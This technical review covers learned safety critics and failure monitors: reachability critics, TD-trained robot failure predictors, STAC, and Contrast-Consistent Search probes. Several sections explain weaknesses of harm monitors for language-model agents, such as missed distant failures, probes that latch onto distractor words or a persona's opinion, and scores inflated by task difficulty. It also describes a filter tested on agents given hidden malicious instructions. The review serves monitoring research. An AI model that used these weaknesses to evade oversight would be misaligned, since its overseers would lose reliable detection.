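The discounted critic comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory for finding the states from which failure is unavoidable. An engineer supplies a margin ℓ(s), which measures the distance to failure and is negative once the system has failed. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the system will ever have if the controller does its best. It satisfies

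V(s) = min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)},

where the maximum runs over the available actions. If V(s) is negative, failure is unavoidable. Replacing the margin with −i(s) gives a version of the binary critic. Standard solvers compute V on a grid of states, but the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so researchers have turned to neural networks.

This equation does not define a contraction either. In 2019, Fisac and colleagues dealt with that by adding a discount factor γ, slightly below 1:

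V(s) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min{ℓ(s), max V(s′)}.

One can read γ as the probability that the episode continues for another step. Each update now multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the equation has only one solution. For the parked car, that solution is its margin while parked. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) still uses this kind of discounting.

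Discounting can make the critic mistake a doomed state for a safe one. Suppose a system will unavoidably fail in k steps, and its margin is 1 until the failure and −1 afterwards. The undiscounted value is correctly −1 throughout, but working backwards through the discounted equation gives 1 − 2γ^k. With γ = 0.99, this is negative only when the failure is at most 68 steps away. At 69 steps or more it is positive, so the critic classifies the state as safe.

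Raising γ lengthens the warning but slows training. With γ = 0.9999, the critic in this example could flag a doomed state 6,931 steps ahead. But each update of all the states is then only guaranteed to reduce the error by 0.01%, so halving the error could take 6,932 updates, compared with 69 when γ = 0.99.

Engineers can compensate by treating low positive values as unsafe too. To catch the failure 200 steps ahead with γ = 0.99, they would have to reject any state with a value below about 0.73. That threshold would also reject a system that could stay at a margin of 0.7 forever. Castellano and colleagues point out that there is no straightforward way to derive the right threshold from the discount factor.

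Several papers from 2026 try to get a unique solution without moving the boundary between safe and unsafe states. El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply each future margin by a positive discount factor that shrinks with time, then take the smallest result. A positive factor doesn't change a margin's sign, so a state that leads to failure keeps a negative value however far off the failure is. They proved that their equation has one solution, and in numerical tests its boundary closely matched a standard solver's.

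A learned version may still miss distant failures. In the example above, this method gives a value of −γ^k, which is about −0.00004 when γ = 0.99 and the failure is 1,000 steps away. Even a tiny error in the network could turn that value positive.

*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats states as unsafe by default. It gives a state a positive value if the system has some chance of reaching a known-safe set from there without breaking a constraint, and a larger value the sooner the system arrives. If the system cannot reach the set this way, the state has the value 0, so the critic has to find a route to safety before it can classify a state as safe. The method still needs a signal for when the system breaks a constraint. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) avoids discounting by fixing a final time and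 working backwards from it, though it notes that discounting can still make learning easier in practice.

### Relying more on what happened

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, try to fix another weakness of the one-step equation, which is that information about a failure moves back only one step per update. They train a critic to predict the worst safety signal that a humanoid robot will produce under its existing controller. The target for each state is computed as follows:

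1. Draw a random number of steps n, with an average of 1/(1 − λ).
2. Find the worst safety signal over the next n recorded steps.
3. With probability δ^n, also include the critic's own estimate for the state n steps later, and use it if it is worse. Otherwise ignore that estimate.

Setting λ to 0 means always looking one step ahead. As λ approaches 1, the target approaches the worst signal in the whole future. The update is a contraction whenever δ is below 1, so λ can be close to 1 without making training unstable. The main experiments use 0.99 for both λ and δ. At those values, according to the formula in the paper's proof, each update reduces the error by about 50%, compared with 1% for ordinary discounting at γ = 0.99.

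The training data came from 2,048 simulated robots running for 1,000 steps each. In one task, the robot had to keep its balance while avoiding balls thrown at it. The table shows how well each critic predicted failures in this task, in simulation and on a physical robot. "Warning time" is the time from the critic's first alarm to the failure, as a share of the time from the start of the episode to the failure. "Missed" is the share of states leading to failure that the critic called safe.

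| Critic | Warning time, simulation | Missed, simulation | Warning time, real robot | Missed, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, discounted | 22.6% | 60.5% | 13.5% | 72.2% |
| λ = 0.5 | 44.8% | 48.0% | 48.8% | 48.4% |
| λ = 0.99 | 99.4% | 6.1% | 73.6% | 30.5% |
| Trained directly on outcomes | 99.7% | 2.1% | 79.6% | 23.2% |

A critic that always raised the alarm would score perfectly on both measures, so the error in the predicted margin matters too. In the simulated ball task, the mean squared error fell only from 0.18 with the one-step method to 0.13 with λ = 0.99. It fell much more, from 1.04 to 0.09, when the robot just had to balance on flat ground.

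The critic improved as it relied more on recorded outcomes and less on its own estimates. The best results in the table come from training directly on the worst signal in the rest of each episode, without a consistency equation. The researchers treat that method as an ideal for comparison because data from real robots often contains only fragments of episodes. The results are still discouraging for anyone hoping that consistency can replace outcomes. Part of the gap may come from limited training, since the simulation tests allowed only 2,000 steps and the one-step method needs many updates to carry information backwards through an episode.

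Looking further ahead did not always help. On the real robot's flat-ground task, λ = 0.5 gave slightly more warning than λ = 0.99 (84.3% versus 80.9%). The researchers suggest that noisy sensors made long-range predictions from simulation less reliable.

Failures in this experiment were common and easy to recognise. At the start of each simulated episode, a random disturbance pushed the robot towards an unsafe state. Engineers wrote the formula for the balance safety signal, which classes the robot as unsafe if its root (the base of its body) is less than 0.2 metres high or leans more than 45 degrees.

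Chen and colleagues also initialize their critic to output "safe" for every input. Because the target takes the worst value, an early false alarm could otherwise spread backwards and reinforce itself. Training on unsafe events in the data then moves the critic's outputs away from "safe". Without such events, the targets and outputs would all stay on the safe side.

A graded margin carries some information even without failures. A robot that leaned 40 degrees and recovered has a worse record than one that never leaned more than 5, and the critic can learn which situations lead to such near misses. An i(s) that is always 0 would be the same for both robots. But someone must first decide to measure closeness to disaster by how far the robot leans.

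### Learning the task and its limits together

Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use a safety critic to train the controller itself. Engineers often add a critic to a finished controller as a filter that overrides dangerous actions. The controller was not trained with safety in mind, so it may keep pushing against the boundary and cause jerky corrections. Rao and colleagues instead learn one value for both safety and task performance. Leaving out the discount and an opponent that disturbs the system, the equation is roughly

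Q(s, a) = min{r(s, a) + expected best Q(s′, a′), Y(s, a)},

where r is the reward for the task and Y is the safety value of the current policy. A low safety value caps the total, so the controller gains nothing from a larger reward that leads towards failure.

The two parts depend on each other, since Y evaluates a policy that comes from Q, and Q uses Y as its cap. A small change in Q can switch the preferred action and change Y abruptly, so the researchers update Y faster than Q. For systems with finite lists of states and actions, they proved that this process approaches the best task performance available within the safe region. The proof requires several conditions, including that learning gets close enough to a safe configuration and that the safety critic gives clearly negative values to actions that could take the system out of the safe region. If the training data contained no failures,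 nothing in it would lead the critic to give any action a negative value.

They tested a neural-network version on 11 simulated control tasks, with an opponent trying to make the controller fail. Across five training runs per task and 300 test episodes per run, its average safety cost was at most 0.03 on every task. A conventional safety filter reached 0.35 on one task, and one of the other methods averaged 152.87 on another. The new method also earned more reward than the filter on 10 of the 11 tasks. On the hopping-robot task Hopper-v4, it scored 3,267, compared with the filter's 1,170.

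The researchers acknowledge that the proof does not apply to neural networks. They also note that the method needs a well-defined, continuous safety margin, which is often hard to specify outside controlled settings.

### Where would the failure signal come from?

All these methods receive i(s) or ℓ(s) from outside, and researchers who have applied them to language models have had to find a substitute. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) chose tasks in which the margin is a simple measurement. The margin was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge for a model steering a simulated car, and the user's budget minus the cart total for a shopping agent.

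Their critic, a small language model trained with the discounted equation, also proposed safer actions. In the driving task it reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for the best general-purpose model they tried and 85.2% for a version with direct access to the simulator's state. However, it identified only 56% of the actions that led to failure, because it overestimated its ability to recover. In the shopping task it kept the cart under $50 from seven of eight starting positions, the same as GPT-4o. The researchers say that many kinds of agent still lack simulators with reliable signals of harmful outcomes.

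*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) trains a critic that reads a model's internal activations while it writes and predicts whether the text will become offensive. The failure signal comes from a classifier trained on about 58 million tweets, and the margin is 0.5 minus the classifier's probability that the text is offensive. The same classifier supplied the correct answers in the evaluation, so a high score means that the critic predicted the classifier's output. Polite instructions for making a weapon might never set off a detector of offensive language, and a critic trained on it would then learn to rate them as safe.

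In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) deal directly with logs that contain no failures. They describe an agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether it is in a protected directory and whether it has write permission. Engineers decide which combinations count as harm and list the states that each tool call could lead to. Baheri and Wei then use the log to estimate how likely each of those states is.

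Researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of a well-behaved agent working in a simulated file system. None contained the hazards they had built into the system, such as changing permissions on production files without confirmation and then deleting them. They first ran a version of the Bellman recursion that treated the recorded frequencies as exact. It estimated zero risk and allowed every action, and an adversarial agent then caused harm every time.

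Their own method treats a call with too little data as if it could lead to the worst state on the engineers' list. It also allows for sampling error in the other calls and assumes that the agent will always choose the most dangerous action still permitted. Using the same log, it blocked 4.2% of the possible combinations of state and action, and the adversary caused no harm. The researchers then put seven agents behind this filter, six of them using language models and some facing hidden malicious instructions. None caused harm in 1,050 episodes in total. Without the filter, the worst agent caused harm in 84.7% of its episodes.

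Both versions applied the same recursion to the same harmless log but made different assumptions about events missing from it. The cautious assumption works only because the engineers had already listed the dangerous states and the calls that might lead to them. If their list omits a possible result of a call, the guarantee no longer holds.

That list is feasible for a file system, where deleting a database is a definite event that software can record. If the harm comes from someone following an agent's advice on building a weapon, developers would have to mark an earlier event as the failure, such as the agent producing workable instructions, and a judge would have to recognise that the instructions are workable. The critic could then learn which steps lead to that failure, provided that developers can stage episodes in which an agent produces such instructions or list the steps that might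 lead it to do so.

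## Predicting robot failures before the task ends

Robots that pick up mugs and close boxes fail often, and a failed attempt usually does little harm. Researchers can therefore collect hundreds of real failures and test how much a monitor depends on them. This section compares two monitors that use consistency over time. One trains on runs labelled as successes or failures, and the other needs only successful runs.

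Both watch a robot policy, the neural network that turns camera images into movements. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models, which also take a written instruction such as "put the mug in the microwave". *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models succeed on up to 80–90% of familiar tasks but only 30–60% of new ones.

### Matching each prediction to the next one

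Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, train a monitor f that reads the history h(t) of a run up to step t and outputs the probability that the run will succeed. Each training run has a single label y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The direct way to train such a monitor, which Gu and colleagues use, pulls the prediction at every step towards y. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues use temporal-difference (TD) learning instead. Their loss for a run of T steps is

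Σ (f(h(t)) − f⁻(h(t+1)))² + (f(h(T)) − y)²,

where the sum runs over every step before the last, and f⁻ is a slightly older copy of the monitor. Only the final term contains the outcome. Each of the other terms pulls a prediction towards the one that follows it. The copy f⁻ stays fixed during each update, so the best value for f(h(t)) is the average of the predictions one step later. This avoids the need for two independent continuations of every situation, which limited the neural-network method of Strahan and colleagues.

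To score predictions made partway through a run, the researchers define the sequential Brier score at step t as the average of (f(h(t)) − y)². Suppose that runs with a given history succeed with probability p. If the monitor outputs f, its expected squared error is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when f = p. Reinforcement learning has a name for this p. If a run earns a reward of 1 for success and nothing otherwise, p is the policy's value function, the average reward it will go on to collect. The researchers' theorem states this link for rewards in general. A value function obeys the Bellman recursion, so TD learning is a natural way to estimate it and may bring some of the data savings described earlier.

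### Mixed results on unseen tasks

The researchers tested four policies (OpenVLA, UniVLA, π0 and π0-FAST) on LIBERO-10, a set of ten long tabletop tasks in simulation. They also used recordings of OpenVLA on a real WidowX arm (532 runs over eight tasks) and of π0-FAST on a real Franka arm (780 runs over 13 tasks). For each combination of policy and task set, they trained the monitors on most of the tasks and held out two or three as unseen. They repeated this with 21 random seeds, holding out different tasks each time.

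The table shows the average results on unseen tasks for a recurrent monitor, a network that has a memory and reads the policy's internal activations step by step. The "constant" column gives the approximate Brier score of a monitor that always predicts the policy's overall success rate.

| Policy and setting | Brier, constant | Brier, direct | Brier, TD | AUROC, direct | AUROC, TD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
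| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.250 | 0.255 | 0.218 | 0.690 | 0.651 |
| OpenVLA, WidowX | 0.248 | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.700 | 0.708 |
| UniVLA, LIBERO | 0.085 | 0.162 | 0.100 | 0.681 | 0.643 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 0.240 | 0.148 | 0.163 | 0.859 | 0.855 |
| π0-FAST, Franka | 0.250 | 0.288 | 0.215 | 0.567 | 0.684 |
| π0, LIBERO | 0.146 | 0.172 | 0.097 | 0.650 | 0.829 |

TD training improved the Brier score in five of the six cases. The exception was π0-FAST in LIBERO, where the score worsened from 0.148 to 0.163, a small difference compared with the variation between seeds. On the Franka arm, TD training did somewhat better than always answering 50%, while direct training did worse. For UniVLA, which succeeds 90.6% of the time, even the TD-trained monitor did worse than the constant answer.

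The effect on ranking was less clear, since AUROC rose in three cases and fell in three. With a smaller network that had no memory, TD gave a lower AUROC than direct training in all six cases. On the Franka arm, AUROC fell from 0.588 to 0.512, which is close to guessing. TD gave the most consistent gains with a recurrent monitor that read only the probabilities the policy gave to its actions or action tokens. It improved both scores in all five cases where the researchers could use that monitor.

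Some of the improvement in Brier scores may come from tuning, because the researchers tuned the TD versions for Brier score but the direct versions from *SAFE* for AUROC. *ActProbe* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) later compared the recurrent versions on policies and tasks that only partly overlapped with the original ones. On unseen tasks, TD raised AUROC by about two to five points in three settings and lowered it by almost 11 in the fourth.

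The learned monitors also do not transfer well to a new environment. When Francis-Meretzki and colleagues trained a monitor on OpenVLA in LIBERO and applied it to OpenVLA on the WidowX arm, its AUROC was 0.537. Its Brier score was 0.413, much worse than a constant prediction would score.

### What the outcome labels contribute

A policy can be uncertain about its actions even when it is certain to succeed, so its confidence can't reliably replace outcome labels as a measure of success. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues give a two-step example. In the first step, the policy always takes the one action that makes the run succeed. In the second, it picks at random between two actions, neither of which affects the outcome. Every run succeeds, yet the probability of the chosen action falls to 50% in the second step. Similarly, a policy may be very uncertain about whether to open or close an empty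 gripper while the arm is moving, when the choice makes no difference to the task.

Outcome labels fix this problem only if they include failures. If every y is 1, a monitor that always outputs 1 makes every term of the loss zero, just as the always-safe monitor fits a record with no disasters. Without labels, the last term would disappear and any constant output would minimise the loss.

The researchers also tested the effect of scarcer failures by removing failed runs from the LIBERO training data. With 30% of the failures left, AUROC on unseen tasks fell from 0.829 to 0.770, and with 10% left it fell to 0.595. The full-data scores match those reported for π0, a policy that fails about 18% of the time. If the researchers used π0 here, the 10% test left roughly four failed runs in the training set.

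### An alarm based on successful runs

*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) introduces a monitor that needs no examples of failed runs. The monitor, STAC (statistical measures of temporal action consistency), looks for disagreement between a robot's successive plans. It therefore checks the consistency of the policy being monitored, unlike TD learning, which makes the monitor's own predictions consistent with one another.

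It works with policies that plan several moves at a time. Suppose each plan covers 16 moves and the robot carries out eight before the policy plans again. The last eight moves of the old plan then cover the same period as the first eight of the new one. STAC uses this overlap as follows:

1. Each time the policy plans, draw a large batch of possible plans from it.
2. Measure the statistical distance between the old and new batches over the moves they share.
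3. Add this distance to a running total for the episode.
4. Raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

Comparing batches of plans avoids false alarms when a task can be done well in more than one way. A policy that could steer around an obstacle on either side might, by chance, plan to go left and then plan to go right. Those two plans would seem to conflict, but two large batches would contain similar shares of each.

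To set the threshold in simulation, the researchers recorded 50 successful runs and took the 95th percentile of their final totals. The total never falls during a run, so a run sets off the alarm only if its final total is above the threshold. About 5% of successful runs under the same conditions should therefore cause a false alarm. For a test on a real robot, they had only ten successful runs, which is too few to set a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate, because a new successful run would have a one in 11 chance of a higher total than all ten.

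This procedure limits false alarms but gives no guarantee of catching failures. Agia and colleagues say that such a guarantee would require data from failed runs. Successful runs show how much the plans normally disagree, but the designers have to assume that the plans disagree more when the robot is about to fail.

That assumption held well in some tests. In one, two simulated robots had to close a box, and STAC caught 99% of the failures while raising false alarms on 6% of the successes. The researchers also changed the size and proportions of the box beyond anything in the policy's training data, and the policy then succeeded 41% of the time. Three detectors that looked for unfamiliar situations raised an alarm on all of these successful runs, because the situations were unfamiliar, while STAC did so on only 7%. When a real robot had to push a chair, STAC caught eight of ten failures and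 raised one false alarm in ten successes.

### When the robot is consistently wrong

A robot can also fail while sticking to the same plan. It may put an object in the wrong place, stall or slowly drift away from its target. In tests where most failures were of this kind, STAC caught only 44% of them.

Agia and colleagues therefore added a second detector, a general-purpose vision-language model such as GPT-4o. It receives a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and judges whether the robot is making progress. Adding this detector raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 93% and the false-alarm rate by seven percentage points. In the chair test, the two detectors together caught all ten failures and still raised only one false alarm. In his Stanford dissertation, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, Agia (2026)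 reports a detection rate of over 97% for the combined system across simulated and real tasks.

The vision-language model adds outside knowledge of what a completed task looks like. It took about 14 seconds to respond, which was acceptable for a stalled robot but too slow for one about to hit something. It also needed the video. When the researchers gave it a single image in the box-closing task, it classified every run as a failure.

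The same weakness would matter for a harm monitor. A software agent steadily carrying out a plan to steal data might show no disagreement between successive plans, so STAC would not raise an alarm. A second detector could help if it recognised data theft, but earlier proposals also assumed a judge of this kind.

STAC has had uneven results on larger policies, which are slow to sample from. Gu and colleagues sampled ten plans at a time, whereas the original used 256. On unseen LIBERO tasks, STAC had the best AUROC of any method for π0-FAST (0.853) but did worse than chance for π0 (0.479). Huang and colleagues used a version that compares just one plan with the next. In tests on a real humanoid robot, it classified zero of 12 runs correctly on one task and one of 12 on another.

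In simulation, however, the single-plan version ranked runs on unseen tasks better than the recurrent TD monitor in all three settings where Huang and colleagues could test both. Their monitor, ActProbe, did better than either. It combines the disagreement between plans with the size of the planned movements, and it learns from labelled successes and failures how to interpret these two measures. It also receives the task description and the time elapsed, so the improvement may not all come from using labels to interpret disagreement. On the real robot it was right in six and five of the 12 runs, no better than chance.

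### Predicting failure or recognising hard tasks?

A monitor can get a high AUROC without detecting anything about how a particular run is going. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows this with language-model agents, using records of the same agent attempting the same task several times.

They give the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second task once. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9. The ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly, ties on 18 and gets one wrong. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. Within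 either task its AUROC is 0.5, because all ten attempts have the same score.

The researchers therefore calculated a within-task AUROC, which compares failures only with successes by the same agent on the same task. More than 99.93% of the pairs in an ordinary AUROC come from different tasks or different agents, so it barely measures whether a predictor can tell an agent's failed runs from its successful runs on the same task. On a collection of 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only each agent's failure rate on each task had an ordinary AUROC of 0.945 and a within-task AUROC of 0.5.

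Predictors that did read the runs were only slightly better than chance early on. In the same collection, one had a within-task AUROC of 0.517 after two turns, although its ordinary AUROC was 0.644. Its within-task AUROC rose to 0.599 after ten turns and 0.653 after 20. A published monitor called Automata scored 0.507 within tasks after one turn, and probes on the hidden states of two other models averaged about 0.51. A weak early signal is still possible. For one of the probed models, the data could rule out a within-task AUROC above roughly 0.55, but not one of 0.53.

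Failures by stronger agents were harder to predict. Across 17 models, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose, from 0.832 for the weakest model to 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. The models differed in other ways too, so the researchers treat this as a correlation.

They also replayed recorded runs under a fixed computing budget to see whether stopping unpromising ones would let an agent solve more tasks. In their main test, stopping runs helped only when the within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the budget. Choosing which tasks to attempt helped much more. Those thresholds wouldn't apply to a harm monitor, because missing a catastrophe is far worse than wasting some computation. But a harm monitor could get a high AUROC in the same way, for example by giving every conversation about virology a high score. That would help developers decide which conversations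 to review, but not when to interrupt one.

The robot studies did not report within-task AUROC, so it is hard to say how much of the monitors' performance comes from recognising difficult tasks. The Franka recordings offer the best check. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, so a predictor given only the task would have an AUROC of 0.5. The direct recurrent monitor for π0-FAST scored 0.859 on unseen LIBERO tasks but 0.567 on the Franka arm. Task difficulty and the change from simulation to a real robot could each explain part of that gap.

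The rise to 0.684 with TD training is therefore some of the better evidence that TD helps a monitor recognise a failing run, but it doesn't show that the monitor gives much warning. All the Franka recordings of a given task have the same length, and the AUROC uses the monitor's highest failure score over the whole recording, which may include time after the robot has visibly failed.

Run length can also reveal the outcome. Successful LIBERO runs stop when the robot finishes, while failed ones continue until they time out. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues therefore calculated AUROC only up to the length of each task's shortest run. Huang and colleagues instead used the first quarter of each run. If they took a quarter of the run's actual length, failed runs had more steps in which to produce a high score. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found this problem in Automata, whose AUROC was 0.630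 a quarter of the way through each run but 0.566 at a fixed turn with a similar amount of input.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues also ran an experiment whose results task difficulty cannot easily explain. They had OpenVLA propose ten actions at a time, simulated the next step for each, and chose the action their monitor rated most likely to lead to success. All ten actions belonged to the same task, so knowing that the task was hard would not have helped to choose between them. On three unseen tasks, OpenVLA succeeded 55% of the time with the TD monitor, 50% with a directly trained monitor, and less often with no monitor.

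## Probes trained so that a statement and its negation get opposite answers

The critics and robot monitors described so far were trained on recorded behaviour, and they learned little about failure because the records contained none. Language models are also trained on text about poisonings, break-ins and industrial accidents, so they may be able to identify a harmful action even if no log contains anything like it. A probe might be able to read that judgement from the model's activations. However, probes are usually trained on labelled examples, so they also learn the labellers' mistakes.

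Burns and colleagues proposed finding the judgement without labels. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), looks for a pattern in the activations that, like truth, takes opposite values for a statement and its negation.

### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

The method starts with a set of yes–no questions. Nobody needs to know the answers.

1. Write out each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two texts, x⁺ and x⁻, form a contrast pair. An example is "Does this command delete the backups? Yes" and "Does this command delete the backups? No".
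2. Run the language model on both texts and record its activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text. Do the same for the "No" texts.
4. Train a linear probe on the results. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number p(x) between 0 and 1, which is meant to be the probability that the text is true.
5. To answer a question, average p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻). A result above 0.5 puts the question in one group and a result below 0.5 puts it in the other.

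Without step 3, the probe could give every pair opposite answers by detecting whether each text ends in "Yes", regardless of the question.

The training loss for each pair is the sum of two terms:

consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Suppose the probe gives the "Yes" text 0.9 and the "No" text 0.2. The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The averaged answer is (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85.

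The trivial solution of 0.5 for both texts has no consistency penalty, but the confidence term adds a penalty of 0.25. Giving both texts 0 makes the confidence term zero, but the consistency term adds a penalty of 1. The total is zero only when one text gets 1 and the other gets 0.

The CCS loss is unsuitable for estimating risk. If a command has a 30% chance of breaking a server, a probe that assigns 0.3 to the statement that it will break and 0.7 to the negation has a loss of 0.09, while a probe that assigns 0 and 1 has a loss of zero. CCS is better suited to questions with definite answers, such as whether a command deletes a file, than to questions about how an unfinished episode will end.

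### What the first experiments found

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Averaged over five models, CCS answered 71.2% of the questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, after a correction for any general preference for one answer. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. (They left a sixth model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on most of the datasets.)

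The researchers also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with absurd answers to other questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it first appeared that a probe can find the right answer when the model's output is wrong.

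The consistency rule may contribute little to these results. Burns and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction in which these differences vary most. It scored 70.1% without using the rule that probabilities must add up to 1. Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* that the contrast pairs mattered more than the exact loss. In their tests, random directions averaged 64%, CCS 71% and probes trained on labels 87%.

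Fry and colleagues also showed that the probe's outputs are not reliable probabilities. On one dataset, a probe on UnifiedQA's encoder (the part that reads the input) gave more confident answers than a probe on its decoder (the part that writes the output), but it was right 52% of the time, compared with 98% for the decoder probe. A developer could not use such outputs to decide when a risk is high enough to stop an agent.

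### Which group is "true"?

Reversing every answer leaves the CCS loss unchanged, so someone still has to choose which group of answers counts as "yes". If that choice, called the sign, were wrong, a harm monitor would stop safe actions and allow dangerous ones.

Burns and colleagues settled this by trying both assignments on the test set and reporting the higher accuracy, and Fry and colleagues did the same. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) likewise chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC. A probe evaluated this way can't score below 50% accuracy, because one that is right 30% of the time counts as 70% accurate.

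The sign is one bit, so a few labelled questions can be enough to determine it. If a probe with the correct sign is right 71% of the time, choosing the sign from one labelled question will be wrong 29% of the time, and choosing it by majority vote over 25 will be wrong about 1% of the time. The labelled questions don't have to involve catastrophes, provided the probe sorts catastrophic and ordinary questions by the same feature.

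Burns and colleagues also described a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. If two statements fall into different groups, one must be true and the other false. Joining them with "and" therefore gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group that contains the "and" statements must be the false group.

This trick requires the probe to work on compound statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) gives some reason to expect this, since probes trained on simple factual statements in Llama-3.1-8B also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though they did better with "and" on several topics. But the trick would also find a sign for a probe that had learned what someone else believes, because a sensible person's beliefs follow the same rules for "and" and "or".

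### Any yes-or-no feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the problem goes far beyond the sign. Take any feature h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h.

The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term is min{h, 1 − h}² = 0, because either h or 1 − h is zero. The probe's loss is therefore zero, and its answer to every question is h.

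Farquhar and colleagues' second theorem covers probes with imperfect losses. Starting from any probe, one can choose any set of questions and replace both outputs for each question with 1 minus the output. In the earlier example, this changes 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the consistency term at 0.01. The confidence term also stays the same after they correct the original formula, which rewarded outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. For 20 questions there are more than a million possible sets of answers, and for each set some probe has the same loss as the original probe.

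The theorems show that these probes exist, but not that training finds them. A linear probe can't compute every possible feature of a text, but this restriction is weak on small datasets. Activations often have more dimensions than there are training questions, so a linear probe can split those questions in almost any way. Which split it learns depends on what stands out most in the activations.

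### Random words and Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They trained each kind of probe from 50 random starting points and checked whether it could tell positive reviews from negative ones. In one experiment they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. The label-free probes had classified the original reviews well, but with the added words their accuracy fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes instead identified the added word every time.

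The next experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and attributed a randomly chosen opinion of the review to her. The label-free probes mostly predicted Alice's opinion. Probes trained on labels still worked, so the activations contained the information about the review itself.

These probes may not have found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt. The effect was also weaker in an instruction-tuned model, where it was clear only when the prompt repeated Alice's view several times.

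Another experiment did not state Alice's opinion on each text. The task was to identify a text's topic, and the prompt included examples of Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, with an explanation that she disliked capitalism and always answered those wrong. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies, though CCS still did well on other topics. The simpler label-free methods stayed accurate on both groups of texts.

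The researchers had set the sign of each probe using only the other topics. A developer who checked a harm probe only on ordinary cases could make the same mistake. The probe might classify theft and vandalism correctly but track someone else's opinion on the one kind of harm for which the developer has no examples.

### Normalising similar questions together

"Banana" and "Shed" succeed as distractions even though both texts in a pair end with the same added word. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both texts the same answer and break the negation rule. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that the probe can instead detect a combination, giving a high value to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and a low value to the other two combinations. The two texts in each pair then get opposite answers,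 and the added word alone determines which text gets the high value. Language models appear to represent some of these combinations as separate directions in their activations.

Subtracting the average over the whole dataset doesn't remove this combination. Within the "Banana" reviews, however, the combination is the same as the difference between "positive" and "negative", which subtraction does remove. Laurito and colleagues therefore changed the normalisation step:

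1. Average the two activations in each pair. Differences between the two texts largely cancel out, leaving what they share, such as the added word.
2. Group the pairs automatically by the similarity of these averages.
3. Subtract the averages for the "Yes" and "No" texts separately within each group.
4. Train the probe as before.

The table shows accuracy on the model Mistral-7B. "Main direction" is the simpler method that looks for the direction of greatest variation.

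| Test | CCS | CCS, grouped | Main direction | Main direction, grouped | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words added | 53% | 77% | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion added | 56% | 77% | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| Misleading claims, plain prompt | 66% | 65% | 66% | 66% | 81% |
| Misleading claims, careful professor | 76% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 81% |

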